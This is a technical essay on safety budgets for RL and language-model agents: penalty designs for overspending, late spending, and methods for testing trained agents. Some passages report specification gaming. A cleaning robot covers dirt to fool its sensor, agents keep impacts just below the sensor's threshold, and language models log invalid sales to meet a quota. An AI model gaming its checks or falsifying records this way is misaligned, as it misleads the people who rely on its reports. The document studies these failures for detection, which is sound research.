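A visible clock made the agents more willing to accept the same offer, much as the courier settles for less. But the test compared agents with and without the countdown, so it doesn't show the same agent refusing an offer with 200 seconds left and accepting it with 20, as late spending would require. Nor does it show a lack of bargaining skill, since the same model closed 98% or more of its deals when the limit was a number of turns. In follow-up tests, verbal hints of urgency sometimes worked better than the exact number of seconds. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which only the quantity matters, and it means that the wording of a budget display may change an agent's behaviour even if the information is the same.

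Other agents stopped long before they had to. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects in which the agents could check their remaining tokens (the units of text a model processes), computing time and hours at any time. Both stopped after spending less than half of their money for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work again. Leftover tokens had no use, so by the courier's rule the agent should have continued while it had any chance of improving the paper.

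In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite fault. They asked five leading agents to predict at each step how much more a task would need, and to raise an alarm when they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks they would probably fail. Stronger agents tended to judge their budgets better, but the correlation was only about 0.35.

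Both habits appear in *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark in which models that interpret images act in a physical environment with a limited number of decisions. When they wrongly declared that they had finished, two models had used a median of 15% and 19% of their budgets, while three others had used about 94% to 96%. Some of the late declarations came with the last decision, when the model had to stop anyway. This wide spread on one benchmark suggests that the models' own habits matter at least as much as the incentive, so it is risky to predict an untested agent's timing from the optimal policy.

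These agents weren't all trained to manage a budget, and an agent rewarded for doing so, such as those in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, has more reason to come close to the courier's rule. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, build something very like that rule into a small controller, which decides before each step whether a language model should think briefly or at length. The controller scores the longer option by

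$$U = \widehat{Q} + \lambda \widehat{G} - p_O\,O - p_H\,H.$$

Here $\widehat{Q}$ is the predicted improvement in the final result, and $\widehat{G}$ is the predicted saving in later work, weighted by $\lambda$. The two subtracted terms represent the value of the budget. $O$ grows with the extra tokens as a fraction of those remaining and with the fraction of rounds left. $H$ measures how far the leftover tokens would fall short of the number needed for a brief thought in every later round. The controller chooses to think at length when $U \ge 0$, and it learns the coefficients $p_O$ and $p_H$ from experience.

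In one setting, a brief thought gets 128 tokens and a long one gets 1,024. With 2,048 tokens left and nine rounds to follow, a long thought leaves 1,024 tokens, which is 128 fewer than nine brief thoughts need, so $H$ is positive. With only one round to follow, 1,024 tokens are enough and $H$ is zero. At the final decision, $O$ and $H$ are both zero, like the courier's threshold in the last round, and the controller accepts any predicted benefit, however small.

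To train the controller, Yan and colleagues restarted tasks from the same point, once with a brief thought and once with a long one, and compared the final results. This directly estimates the value of spending a unit now, and the method could in principle be applied to a safety budget in a simulator. Yan and colleagues built in the late readiness by writing the terms so that they disappear at the end, and training could only set their weight before then.

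## Setting what happens at and beyond the limit

Unlike the courier, an agent in training can usually exceed its budget, so the designer has to decide what happens when it does. The run can end, the agent can lose its reward, or it can receive a penalty that is fixed, grows with the excess, or adapts during training. The choice affects how the agent behaves both before and after it exceeds the budget.

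### A courier with nothing left to spend

Suppose the courier has used its last unit with ten rounds to go, and nothing physically prevents another shortcut.

If a breach ends the day but the courier keeps the time it has saved, the courier will take a fourth shortcut after using its budget of three, because obeying the limit would earn it nothing more. The budget is then effectively four. The courier chooses the extra shortcut as carefully as it would any single unit of budget, at first holding out for a saving of 0.85.

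If a breach instead voids the whole day's reward, the courier obeys the limit, but only while it has enough reward to lose. Suppose an action adds 0.5 to an agent's reward but carries a 10% risk of a breach, and the agent otherwise expects a total of $S$ for the day. The action is worthwhile if $0.9(S+0.5) > S$, so the agent takes the risk only if $S$ is below 4.5.

A single penalty of 2 for going over the budget does much worse. By incurring it once, the courier can take all ten remaining shortcuts, which together save 5 on average, because further harm adds no penalty. The same penalty does deter the courier in the last three rounds, when it can no longer expect to save more than 2, so a single fixed penalty encourages early breaches. A penalty of 2 for each excess shortcut would prevent them all, because no shortcut saves more than 1.

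With a lower charge of 0.8 per excess shortcut, a courier that has used up its budget takes any offer above 0.8, whatever the time of day. It takes an average of two excess shortcuts in ten rounds. The charge also changes what the courier does before the budget is gone. It never turns down a saving above 0.8 to wait for a larger one, because it can always take an excess shortcut later for a charge of 0.8.

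An adaptive charge works the same way within a day. Between days, the training program raises the charge if the courier has exceeded the limit too often or by too much, and otherwise lowers it.

| What a breach brings | With one unit and ten rounds left | With no units and ten rounds left | After the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day ends, reward kept | Plans as if it had two units | Takes one more shortcut | No further harm is possible |
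| The whole day's reward is void | Plans as under a strict ban | Takes none | Has no reason to cause or avoid harm |
| One penalty of 2 | Takes every shortcut | Takes all ten | Takes every shortcut |
| 0.8 per excess unit | Accepts anything above 0.8, and sometimes less | Accepts anything above 0.8 | Still pays for each unit |
| An adaptive charge per excess unit | As above, at the current charge | As above, at the current charge | As above, at the current charge |

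Sauté's flat penalty, like an absorbing violation state, gives the agent no reason to limit further harm after a breach. But because the penalty replaces the reward, the agent also has nothing to gain from causing more harm.

The rule also gives no penalty for a breach on the last step of an episode, however large $n$ is, because Sootla and colleagues base the reward for each step on the budget remaining *before* that step's cost. The problem doesn't arise in their theory, which assumes a task without an end. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the budget remaining *after* the cost, which removes the problem.

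### Breaching to get out

An agent can even gain by ending the run early. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 per step, 50 steps remain, and a breach ends the episode with a penalty of 20. Carrying on loses 50 and breaching at once loses 20, so the agent does better by 30 if it breaches. A reward for finishing would have to exceed 30 to make carrying on the better choice. With fewer than 20 steps left, carrying on is better even without that reward, so this failure too occurs early in a run.

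In imitation learning, where a program learns a reward from demonstrations, researchers call the same problem termination bias. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes agents whose learned reward is negative at every step, so they tend to end the episode as soon as they can, even if the task is unfinished.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, work out how large the penalty must be when unsafe states end the run. They prove that an optimal agent minimises its chance of ending in one if the penalty exceeds

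$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards for a step. $D$ is the longest time, on average, that any policy could take to finish from any state. $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely, and it is 1 when outcomes are certain. With rewards between −1 and 0 and a run of 50 steps, the penalty has to exceed 50. If even the careful policy breaches half the time, $C$ is 0.5 and the figure doubles to 100, because avoiding the breach now gains the agent only half as much.

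A designer seldom knows $D$ or $C$, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty from the gap between the lowest and highest values it has predicted so far. They don't recommend simply choosing a huge penalty. In their test on a small grid with lava, larger penalties slowed learning.

When the agent has much to gain by continuing, ending the run makes it too cautious instead. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could halt a robot policy during fine-tuning. Even with the extra fine-tuning reward fixed at zero, ending the episode at each halt taught the policy to avoid interventions "at all costs", and its success rate collapsed. The paper's remedy is to stop the run but keep the estimated value of the next state in the learning update, as if the run had continued. A designer who did this with a safety budget would need a separate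 penalty, because ending the run would no longer penalize the agent.

### How large a fixed penalty should be

An agent that discounts the future may also ignore a penalty because it comes too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers unsafe states that the agent can't leave and that bring a penalty of $C$ at every step (a different $C$ from the one above). Suppose an unsafe action leads to such a state within $H$ steps. At best, the agent earns $r_{\max}$ until then, while an agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}$ forever. Comparing the two totals shows that the safe action always wins if

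$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $H = 100$, a penalty of about 1.7 per step is enough for a discount factor of 0.99, but the bound rises to about 37,600 for a discount factor of 0.9. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) finds the same exponential growth and warns that a short-sighted agent may need an extremely large penalty. It also proves that, under its assumptions, any penalty above some threshold gives the optimal policies of the constrained problem, so in theory a designer could just choose a very large one.

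Very large penalties can disturb training. Sootla and colleagues tried six penalty sizes on the double pendulum with a budget of 40. Each row of the table covers 500 test runs.

| Penalty $n$ | Mean safety cost | 95th percentile of safety cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.6 | 39.7 | 74.9 |
| 10 | 38.4 | 39.5 | 71.7 |
| 100 | 37.7 | 39.7 | 79.3 |
| 1,000 | 38.2 | 39.4 | 84.0 |
| 10,000 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 79.0 |
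| 100,000 | 37.9 | 39.5 | 76.4 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with outlying safety costs. At penalties of 10,000 and 100,000, outliers reappeared in both safety cost and reward. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary reward for a step lies between 0 and 1. A network that must predict penalties of 100,000 can easily miss a difference of half a point in reward.

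Even so, at most about 25 of the 500 runs in any row can have broken the limit, because the 95th percentile was always below 40. One reason for the low number is that an agent loses reward by breaching even when $n = 0$. The penalty replaces the reward, so an agent that breaches at step 50 earns nothing for the other 150 steps. A positive penalty matters most late in a run, because without one an agent that breaches at step 195 loses almost nothing. The test didn't record when in a run the breaches happened.

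### Charging for the excess

A charge that grows with the excess keeps further harm expensive after a breach, and it gives the agent more to learn from. Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that a flat penalty makes all breaches equally bad, so a run that went slightly over teaches the agent no more than one that went far over. In their method, the limit applies to the average excess,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-B,\,0)\big] \le 0,$$

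where $C$ is again the total safety cost of a run. Runs that stay under the budget can't offset runs that exceed it, as they can under an average limit. The agent pays a price $\lambda$ per unit of expected excess, and the training program adjusts the price after looking at a batch of fresh runs:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{mean excess} - \epsilon)\big)$$

$\eta$ sets how fast the penalty weight adjusts. Without the small tolerance $\epsilon$, the weight could never fall, because the mean excess is never negative. The program keeps separate weights for different starting budgets, so an agent can't make up for exceeding a tight budget by staying within a loose one.

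Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested the method with a budget of 25 on a simulated car that had to reach goals among hazards. They also trained the same agent under a limit on the average cost. Each figure comes from five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

| | Limit on the average cost | Charge for the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes over the budget | 36.4% | 9.4% |
| Mean cost of those episodes | 46.0 | 31.4 |
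| Mean cost of all episodes | 24.4 | 11.0 |
| Mean reward | 34.0 | 33.3 |

Breaches became about a quarter as common, and their average excess fell from 21 units to 6.4, while reward fell by 2%. This is strong evidence that the excess charge works better than an average limit, but the test didn't include a fixed penalty in the same agent. The remaining breaches are consistent with the incentive the charge creates. It starts from zero at the limit, so an overrun of half a unit adds only half of $\lambda$ to the charge, and an agent that can't predict its costs exactly has little reason to leave a margin. Errors in the agent's predictions and the tolerance would have a similar effect, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

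A designer can combine the two ideas by making the penalty jump at the limit and then rise steadily beyond it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires describe a rule by Jiang and colleagues that penalizes the agent at the breach for all the harm it has caused so far in the run, and then for each further unit. With a budget of 25 and a penalty of 1 per unit, the 26th unit adds a penalty of 26 and the 27th adds 1. The agent has good reason to stop at 25, and it is still penalized for further harm if it fails. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that such a sudden jump may be hard for a network to learn. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) argues that penalties of this general kind can represent limits on the average, on the chance of a breach or on the tail average.

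### Harm that the counter misses

All of these charges depend on recorded harm. Suppose a warehouse robot has to push a pallet into place, and its collision sensor doesn't register impacts that do less than 1 unit of harm. The sensor would record all 10 units of harm from one hard shove, but none of the 10.8 units from twelve nudges of 0.9 each.

If each of the eleven extra steps reduces the robot's reward by 0.1, nudging loses 1.1 in reward and saves 10 units of budget. The robot gains by nudging whenever a unit of budget is worth more than 0.11 in reward. The incentive is therefore strongest when the budget is nearly gone, and a larger penalty strengthens it further. Whether this is boundary gaming depends on whether small impacts add up. The robot has found the gentle method that the designer wanted if a nudge of 0.9 does no damage, but if each nudge wears away the racking a little, the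 robot does more damage than before and none of it is recorded.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) measured a related failure, specification gaming, in which an agent scores well by the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. A robot on a grid of 25 cells could either vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counted the cells that didn't look dirty. After 500 episodes of training on the sensor's score, the robot covered two of the four pieces of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

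Osei then added a cost of 1 for each piece the robot covered, and 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. In this small world, those are the only ways to fool the sensor, so for every run

$$\text{gain in sensor score} = \text{dirt delivered} + \text{cost}.$$

A hard cap of $K$ on the cost would therefore guarantee that the sensor overstates the cleaning by at most $K$ pieces, but it would also let the robot cover $K$ pieces per run without penalty. Osei proved the guarantee but didn't test the cap. The experiment used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost, and the new robot delivered two pieces and covered none. That robot also trained for 800 episodes, with demonstrations of honest cleaning making up half of each batch. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's real cleaning fell back towards the first robot's level, so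 the penalty alone may not be enough to teach the longer, honest method.

Osei reports no gaming of the constraint itself, and the results give little sign of any. The new robot did end its test run with a cost of 1, which means that it picked up a piece of dirt and never delivered it, although the paper says that the policy was free of abandonment. Without discounting, this lowers the robot's total reward, since picking up dirt earns 1 and still holding it at the end loses 2. But training discounted the future by 5% per step, and the penalty came only at the end. Fourteen or more steps before the end, the discounted penalty is less than 1, so picking up dirt and keeping it gives a higher discounted reward than leaving it on the floor.

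Delivering the dirt would have earned even more reward, and the robot couldn't observe how many steps were left. Osei mentions that it tended to move back and forth near the edges of the grid, so it probably got stuck, though one test run on one layout isn't enough to be sure. The delayed penalty is still a weakness in the design, and a robot that could observe the number of steps left could exploit it.

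Language models also alter records to meet a target. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models such as Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 eight tasks where they could score well by unintended means. In one, a model had to log confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, and the valid sales fell short of its quota. Models often logged an invalid sale to reach it. Across the tasks, telling a model not to exploit the setting, or letting it give up, substantially reduced such behaviour but didn't eliminate it. An agent that logs its own harm would have the same opportunity to alter the record, although a safety budget sets a maximum rather than a minimum.

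### Ten reward rules for language-model agents

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, by Tom Lamb and colleagues (October 2026), is the broadest comparison of consequences for overspending, though its budgets cap resources rather than harm. Lamb and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In AppWorld, the agents did everyday digital tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. Their budget limited tokens, app calls or steps, where one step could contain several calls. In BabyAI, a grid world described in text, the budget limited turns. Each agent managed one kind of budget at six different levels and saw the total and remaining amounts at every turn.

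A solved task earned 1 and a failed one 0, before any adjustment for spending. The table gives the adjusted reward for a solved task under ten rules, calculated from the paper's formulas. The last column shows how far each rule fell below the best rule at each budget, on average, in percentage points of tasks solved within budget.

| Rule | Budget exactly used | 10% over | Twice the budget | Average shortfall |
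|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive price plus a charge by size | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 2.92 |
| Reward void | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Straight-line charge on all spending | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 3.75 |
| S-shaped charge on the excess | 1 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 3.82 |
| S-shaped charge on all spending | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 4.31 |
| Reward shrinks exponentially with the excess | 1 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 4.32 |
| Fixed reward of −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
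| Adaptive price only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.46 |
| Run cut off at the budget | 1 | not possible | not possible | 7.56 |
| Straight-line charge on the excess only | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 14.01 |

(The two adaptive rules appear at their highest price.)

Lamb and colleagues also trained agents on the task reward alone. These agents saw the same budget information but spent much the same whatever the budget, though they spent more on harder tasks. Agents with a reason to save did adapt to the budget. With a budget of ten steps, the 9B agents under three of the rules made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with about 1 for the agent trained on the task reward alone. In Sauté's test without a penalty, seeing the budget was likewise not enough to make the agent stay within it.

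The weakest rule deducts at most half a point, so a solved task is worth at least 0.5 however much the agent spends, while a failure within the budget is worth nothing. With a penalty this low, the agent has an incentive to overspend whenever that makes success likely enough.

Cutting runs off at the limit makes overspending impossible in training, but the agent never sees what would have followed. If training voids the reward instead, the run continues and the agent can learn from all of it. Lamb and colleagues think this is why voiding the reward worked better than cutting runs off.

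A fixed penalty on its own can also leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Each update depends only on the differences between eight runs of the same task with the same budget. If all eight exceed the budget and fail, a fixed penalty lowers every result equally and has no effect on the update. A penalty that grows with the excess still favours the run that exceeded the budget least. This is a good argument for combining the two, and it should hold for safety costs under any training method that compares runs in this way.

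The adaptive penalty is meant to keep the overspending rate at 5% for each budget. For the larger model, each update changed the penalty by 0.06 times the difference between the actual rate and the target. If 45% of runs overspent, the penalty would rise by 0.024 per update and reach the combined rule's maximum of 0.5 after 21 updates. If none did, it would fall by only 0.003 per update. Because the penalty can't exceed that maximum, the program can't guarantee the 5% rate.

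The maximum also makes this rule a poor model for a safety budget. Lamb and colleagues chose it so that solving a task over budget is never worth less than failing within budget. That order is reasonable for tokens, but a designer whose budget limits injuries wants the opposite. Among the ten rules, only the fixed reward of −1 ranks every failure within budget above every success over budget. That rule ranked seventh by tasks solved within budget, but its agents generally stayed within budget most often. The shortfall treats a breach and a harmless failure alike, so a designer of safety budgets should give more weight to how often the agents stayed within budget.

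Neither the voided reward nor the fixed −1 penalizes a larger excess more heavily, yet the overruns under both were comparatively small. This is encouraging, but it doesn't justify the single penalty that let the courier take ten shortcuts. The courier kept its savings, whereas both of these rules take away the reward for solving the task, so an agent that has gone over the limit has nothing to gain by continuing.

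The exact ranking is uncertain because most comparisons used one training run per rule. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the weakest rule with two more seeds, its results at intermediate budgets differed by about ten points between seeds. The gap between 2.92 and 3.33 therefore means little. Still, in the repeated runs the weakest rule generally did worse than the S-shaped penalty on the excess, except at the loosest budgets.

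The appendices report how much the agents spent in a run and how far they exceeded their budget, but not when in the run they spent it. They contain only two anecdotes about planning. In BabyAI, an agent with seven turns sent seven moves in a single turn and finished in four turns. In AppWorld, an agent with two of its fifteen steps left combined several deletions into one step. Both agents were saving turns or steps, so neither example is evidence of late spending.

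## Testing a trained agent for late spending and boundary gaming

A test for late spending starts with a record of every step, because the final total doesn't show when the agent spent its budget or which opportunities it turned down. The tester then compares the agent with the best possible one and reruns it with altered inputs to find out what triggers the spending.

### Recording each decision

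At every step, the tester logs the safety cost, the opportunity, the remaining budget, the time left and anything else the agent observes. The log must include opportunities the agent declined, because otherwise a patient agent looks the same as one that had no opportunities. If a shield can replace actions, the tester must log both the action the policy proposed and the one the robot took.

Test runs should continue after the agent has spent its budget, as they did when Lamb and colleagues measured compliance. If the program ends each run at the limit, every run will count as compliant, regardless of what the agent has learned.

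The tester also needs a second, finer measure of harm, for example from the simulator's internal state. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thorough the detection was whenever a report lists zero adverse events. A safety budget needs the same check if its counter ignores small impacts.

### Estimating the chance of spending

From the log, the tester estimates

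$$p(x,k,n) = \Pr(\text{agent spends} \mid \text{opportunity } x,\ \text{remaining budget } k,\ \text{steps left } n).$$

Late spending shows up as a rise in $p$ as $n$ falls, with everything else fixed. For the courier, the tester could collect all offers close to 0.6 that arrived with one unit left, and compare early rounds with late ones. Telling a 10% chance from a 20% chance takes about 200 early offers and 200 late ones (for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). Each offer should come from a different run, because decisions within a run aren't independent.

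Ordinary runs leave gaps in this record. An optimal courier that starts a five-round day with two units never enters the last round with both, because with two rounds left it accepts any offer, so logs of its days can't show what it would do in that situation. The tester can fill such gaps by starting runs partway through, with a chosen budget and time. If the policy reads only its current observation, the tester can simply feed that observation to the network and read off the probability of each action. But these results mean less for combinations of budget and time that the agent hardly ever met in training.

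### Incentive or learning failure

In a small version of the task, with few places, whole-unit costs and a short horizon, the Bellman equation gives the optimal decision in every situation. The tester trains an agent on that version, with the same reward, discounting, penalty and ending rule, and compares its decisions with the optimal ones. If the optimal and trained agents both spend late, the design is the cause. More training won't remove the late spending and may strengthen it. If the trained agent departs from the optimum, the training is at fault, and a new limit may not help.

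The table compares three couriers with one unit for five rounds.

| Courier | Lowest saving accepted | Chance that the unit goes in the last round | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Falls from 0.742 to 0 | 16% | 0.775 |
| Ignores the clock | 0.585 in every round | 5% | 0.738 |
| Holds out | 0.9 in the first four rounds, then 0 | 66% | 0.655 |

The courier that holds out and the optimal courier both spend late. But the courier that holds out saves its unit of budget for the last round four times as often as the optimal one, and loses about 15% of the reward by doing so. The incentive can't explain the extra delay, because an agent that followed the incentive would spend sooner.

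The courier that ignores the clock loses less than 5%, so a noisy training run may never produce late spending. Its absence from one trained agent is therefore weak evidence that the design creates no incentive to spend late, and a better learner might still do so.

Lost reward is a better yardstick than the number of decisions that differ from the optimum, because several timings can be equally good.

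The comparison also has to use the policy that is optimal for the reward the agent was trained on. The bridge study, *COOL-MC*, compared its policy's failure probability with the lowest that any policy could achieve, which was zero, and treated the gap as a sign that the policy was suboptimal. But the reward in that study also favoured saving money, so a policy that maximises it might accept some failures. The gap alone can't show whether the reward or the training caused the failures.

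In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a learning failure. They tested several methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a limit of 25 on the average cost. Their version of Sauté met the limit in only a quarter of the cases, and on most of the easiest tasks it behaved much like an agent with no limit. A Lagrangian method met the limit in 96% of cases, so it was achievable, and an optimal Sauté agent with a large enough penalty would have met it too.

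The two remaining possible causes are the training and a penalty that was too small. Training for longer with the same penalty would test the first, and raising the penalty moderately would test the second. The learner's general settings also matter. On one task, Tomilin and colleagues reduced how far each update could change the policy, without changing the incentives, and the reward of three other methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

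### Totals just under the limit

Next, the tester plots the final harm totals of many runs and looks for a cluster just under the limit. If the cluster moves when the designer moves the limit, the limit is shaping the agent's behaviour. If it doesn't move, the task probably produces that amount of harm anyway.

A pile-up at the limit does not prove gaming, because the optimal courier with one unit also finishes every day exactly at the limit. To look for gaming, the tester plots the same runs again using the finer measure of harm. If the recorded totals stop at 9.9 out of 10 while the finer totals reach 20, the agent is benefiting from a gap in the counting. A plot of single impacts may show where the gap is, for instance if they cluster at 0.9 when the sensor does not record anything below 1. For a budget that renews, the tester should also add up the harm over windows that span the reset.

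### Changing one input at a time

Logs show when an agent spends, but not which information it is responding to. To find out, the tester reruns the same policy from the same starting points, with the same random events where possible, changing only one thing.

| What the tester changes | Result to look for | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The displayed budget, but not the true one | The agent accepts worse opportunities when the display is higher | It rations its spending by the display |
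| The displayed time, but not the true time | It accepts worse opportunities when less time seems to be left | The clock causes late spending |
| The true horizon, but not the displayed time | Harm appears after the point where runs used to end | The old horizon hid some of the harm |
| The reset date, together with its display | The peak in spending moves with the reset | The agent times its spending by the reset |
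| The recording threshold, followed by retraining | Typical impacts shift to just below the new threshold | Training favours harm that the counter misses |

If the peak in spending stays at the same time of day when the reset moves, good opportunities probably cluster at that time. If changing the displayed time has no effect, the agent may be ignoring the clock, or it may be judging the time from something else, such as a falling battery level.

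Testing the threshold's effect on behaviour requires retraining the agent, because a trained policy can respond only to what it observes. The robot that nudged its pallet with impacts of 0.9 would probably keep doing so under a new threshold of 0.5, unless seeing its displayed budget fall changed its behaviour. The new threshold immediately exposes the hidden harm, however, because the twelve nudges now count as 10.8 units. If a retrained robot then switches to nudges of 0.45, the threshold is shaping its behaviour.

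The 2022 paper that introduced the *COOL-MC* software separates the displayed value from the true one for a taxi with a limited fuel tank. The policy's input shows a fuel level of 6 whenever the tank holds between 6 and 10 units, while the real fuel runs down as usual. In the bridge study, by contrast, the true and displayed budgets changed together. When the budget rose from 9 to 11 units, the probability of exhausting it fell from 2.0 to 0.5 in a million. Gross takes this as a sign of sensible behaviour, but a policy that didn't use the displayed budget could give the same result, because a larger budget is harder to exhaust. Lamb and colleagues never removed the budget display, so their results can't separate its effect from those of the rewards and the advice in the prompt.

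An altered display can also confuse the network, as may have happened in the bridge study, and the resulting behavior can look like gaming. A courier trained with two units has rarely if ever encountered "one round left, two units", so accepting a poor offer there is weak evidence of its habits.

The safest test swaps only values that are both common in the agent's current situation. For example, the courier with one unit left often has either four or two rounds remaining. Where this isn't possible, the tester can add a control by changing the display to an equally unusual value that creates no incentive to spend. If harm rises just as much with the control, confusion is the likelier explanation. The tester can also lower the displayed time in steps. An incentive should make the agent readier to spend at each step, whereas confusion wouldn't necessarily produce that pattern. If the courier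 also starts bumping into door frames, the new input has probably disrupted its whole policy.

Training with random budgets and horizons would cover more combinations of the two, but it would also produce a different agent, which may not behave like the one under test.

### Checking every situation the policy can reach

For a small enough task, the tester can replace sample runs with *model checking*, which calculates the probabilities exactly. The program starts from the initial state, looks up the trained policy's action, and adds every state that could follow, with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Because the policy determines the action in every state, the result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them.

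Let $h(s)$ be the probability of ever reaching a failure from state $s$, where "failure" could mean a collision or an exhausted budget. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 in any state from which failure is impossible. Everywhere else,

$$h(s) = \sum_{s'} P\big(s' \mid s, \pi(s)\big)\, h(s'),$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action. Suppose a courier with one unit accepts any saving above 0.5. Its probability of using the unit is 0.5 with one round left, $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ with two, and 0.875 with three. The chain also contains the policy's action at every combination of situation, budget and time that it can reach, so the tester can look up late spending directly.

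Many trained policies choose at random among several actions, and the chain has to include them all. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) weights each action's outcomes by the probability that the policy picks it, and compares this with a shortcut that follows only the most likely action. In a simplified climbing game with falling objects, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 and the full method gave 1. The test had no time limit, so even a small chance of a fatal move at each step could add up to certainty. The shortcut would also miss a courier that takes a bad offer one time in twenty. The full method took about 22 minutes, and the shortcut took about two and a half.

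Following one policy keeps the chain smaller than the full decision process. For the three bridges, the full process had about 157,000 states and 51 million transitions, while the chain for the failure question had about 28,000 states and 227,000 transitions. The software built and checked this chain in under a minute. However, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the 2022 version could check a collision-avoidance task with 1.8 million reachable states but failed at 3 million. Adding a budget brings a task closer to that limit, because 5,000 situations, eleven budget levels and twenty time steps can make 1.1 million combinations.

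The method also requires separate, countable states and a policy without hidden memory. A policy that reads its remaining budget from its observation qualifies, but an agent that reads a growing transcript qualifies only if the transcript becomes part of the state, which soon makes the chain far too large.

When the full decision process is small enough, the tester can check both it and the Markov chain that the policy produces, as *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) does for sepsis treatment. Checking the full process gives the best and worst results that any policy could achieve.

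These probabilities are exact only for the model, so they leave out any way of causing harm that the model leaves out. Training can make this worse. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) points out that a planner that optimises against a faulty model is driven towards the places where the model is most wrong. Random trials are a poor way to find these faults. If a rule comes into play in a fraction $r$ of trials, $N$ trials all miss it with probability $(1-r)^N$, which is 37% for a one-in-a-thousand rule and a thousand trials. The tester should therefore compare the model with reality on the trained agent's own behaviour.

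### How many runs are enough

When a task is too large for model checking, the tester has to rely on sample runs. If each run breaks the limit with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. For 100 clean runs it gives 2.95%, or roughly $3/n$, so an agent that breaks its limit in about 3% of runs could still pass. The calculation also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 40 of the 100 runs still had budget left near the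 end, a clean record in those 40 is consistent with a late violation rate of up to about 7%.

To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes many more runs than ruling out a common one. *SCARCE* (2026) reports that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes around ten million runs. Even eight failures in 100,000 runs, a count that appears in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), leave a 95% interval for the failure rate of about 3.5 to 15.8 per 100,000.

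A tester can estimate the rate of rare violations with fewer runs because a run usually has to pass through intermediate totals before it exceeds the budget. *SCARCE* builds on subset simulation, which splits a tiny probability into a product of moderate ones. Suppose harm comes in single units and the budget is 10. If a tenth of runs reach 8 units, a tenth of those reach 9, a tenth of those reach 10 and a tenth of those reach 11, the violation rate is one in 10,000. The tester can estimate each of these fractions from hundreds or thousands of runs, starting each later stage from saved states of runs that reached the previous one.

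No finite number of clean runs brings the upper limit on a policy's violation rate to zero. Sootla and colleagues write that their method delivered safe policies "with probability 1" on the pendulum swing-up task, but their evidence was five training runs with 100 test runs each. After 100 clean test runs, a policy's violation rate could still be as high as about 3%. Claiming probability one requires an argument that covers every possible run, such as a proof or an exhaustive check of a model.

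The tester also cannot pool the five sets into 500 clean runs and report an upper limit of 0.6%, because the test runs of one policy share whatever that policy learned. Suppose one training run in five produces a policy that breaks the limit half the time. A newly trained policy then has a 10% violation rate on average, yet the probability that five training runs produce no such policy is $0.8^5$, or 33%. The sample size for estimating how often training produces a bad policy is five, and five good policies are compatible with a rate of up to 45%.

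Differences between training runs can even reverse a result. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained language models three times with the same reward and measured how much their behaviour depended on one factor. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant within its own run, so an analyst with only one run could have confidently reported an effect in either direction.

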